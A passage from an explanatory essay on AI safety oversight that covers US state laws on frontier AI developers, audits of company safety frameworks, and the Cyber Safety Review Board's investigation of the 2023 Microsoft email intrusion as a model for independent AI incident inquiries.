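Three US states have passed laws requiring some of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue only 72 hours to report, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. Illinois has gone furthest. Its law, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on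 Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These laws build on policies that the companies had already written. This makes the rules practical, but a company can still loosen its own framework, and it may interpret it in its own favor. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its framework required for a coding model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. An outside body with authority to interpret the framework could have settled the dispute.

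The penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law covers. A two-week training pause would probably cost a leading laboratory far more. The reporting duties may matter more than the fines, because they can alert customers, journalists and other laboratories to a problem. But like the White House's reporting rule, they don't cover incidents that a company hasn't found.

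Audits could help find missing filters, depending on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already plans a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but under its policy the review will not judge substantive outcomes. A reviewer who checked only procedures in February 2026 could have confirmed that Anthropic had published a risk report and still missed that the report left out the contractor platforms. To find the missing filters, an auditor would have had to get a list of every system that ran the models and try a forbidden request on each. This is routine work, like checking whether McKinsey's endpoints required a login.

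Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside normal management, the power to approve the choice of reviewer. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so by August, according to The Next Web.

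### The inquiry into Microsoft

Audits look for problems before an accident, and independent investigations examine its causes afterward. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and private companies, showed what such an investigation can find at a company that sells secure computing. President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021.

In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that its email service accepted. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the key dated from 2016. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand as a precaution, but it stopped in 2021 because the process had contributed to a major outage, and it had not set up an automatic system to replace them instead.

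The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The State Department, a customer, had noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board also compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked. Most of the AI cases include no such comparison. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, and the board found that the company left this explanation uncorrected for months after realizing it had no evidence for it, even as the board kept asking.

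The inquiry had some effect. Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board raised and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. These steps don't show how much safer its systems became, and Microsoft had begun a security program before the findings appeared. But the board, an outside body, had established facts about the company's decisions that Microsoft's public account had left out or got wrong.

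The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, before the board could repeat the exercise with an AI company. They were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks at the time. The board had no power to compel testimony or documents, so it depended on companies to cooperate. Some of its private-sector members worked for firms that competed with those it might investigate.

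Barkett and colleagues favor a different model, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents independently of the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. An equivalent for AI could interview the OpenAI staff who let the hacking tests continue on June 27. It would need a legal right to records and protection from closure by the government. Barkett and colleagues also want employees to be able to report near misses anonymously and without blame, as aviation workers already can. Investigators could then study cases where a safeguard was missing but nothing went wrong.
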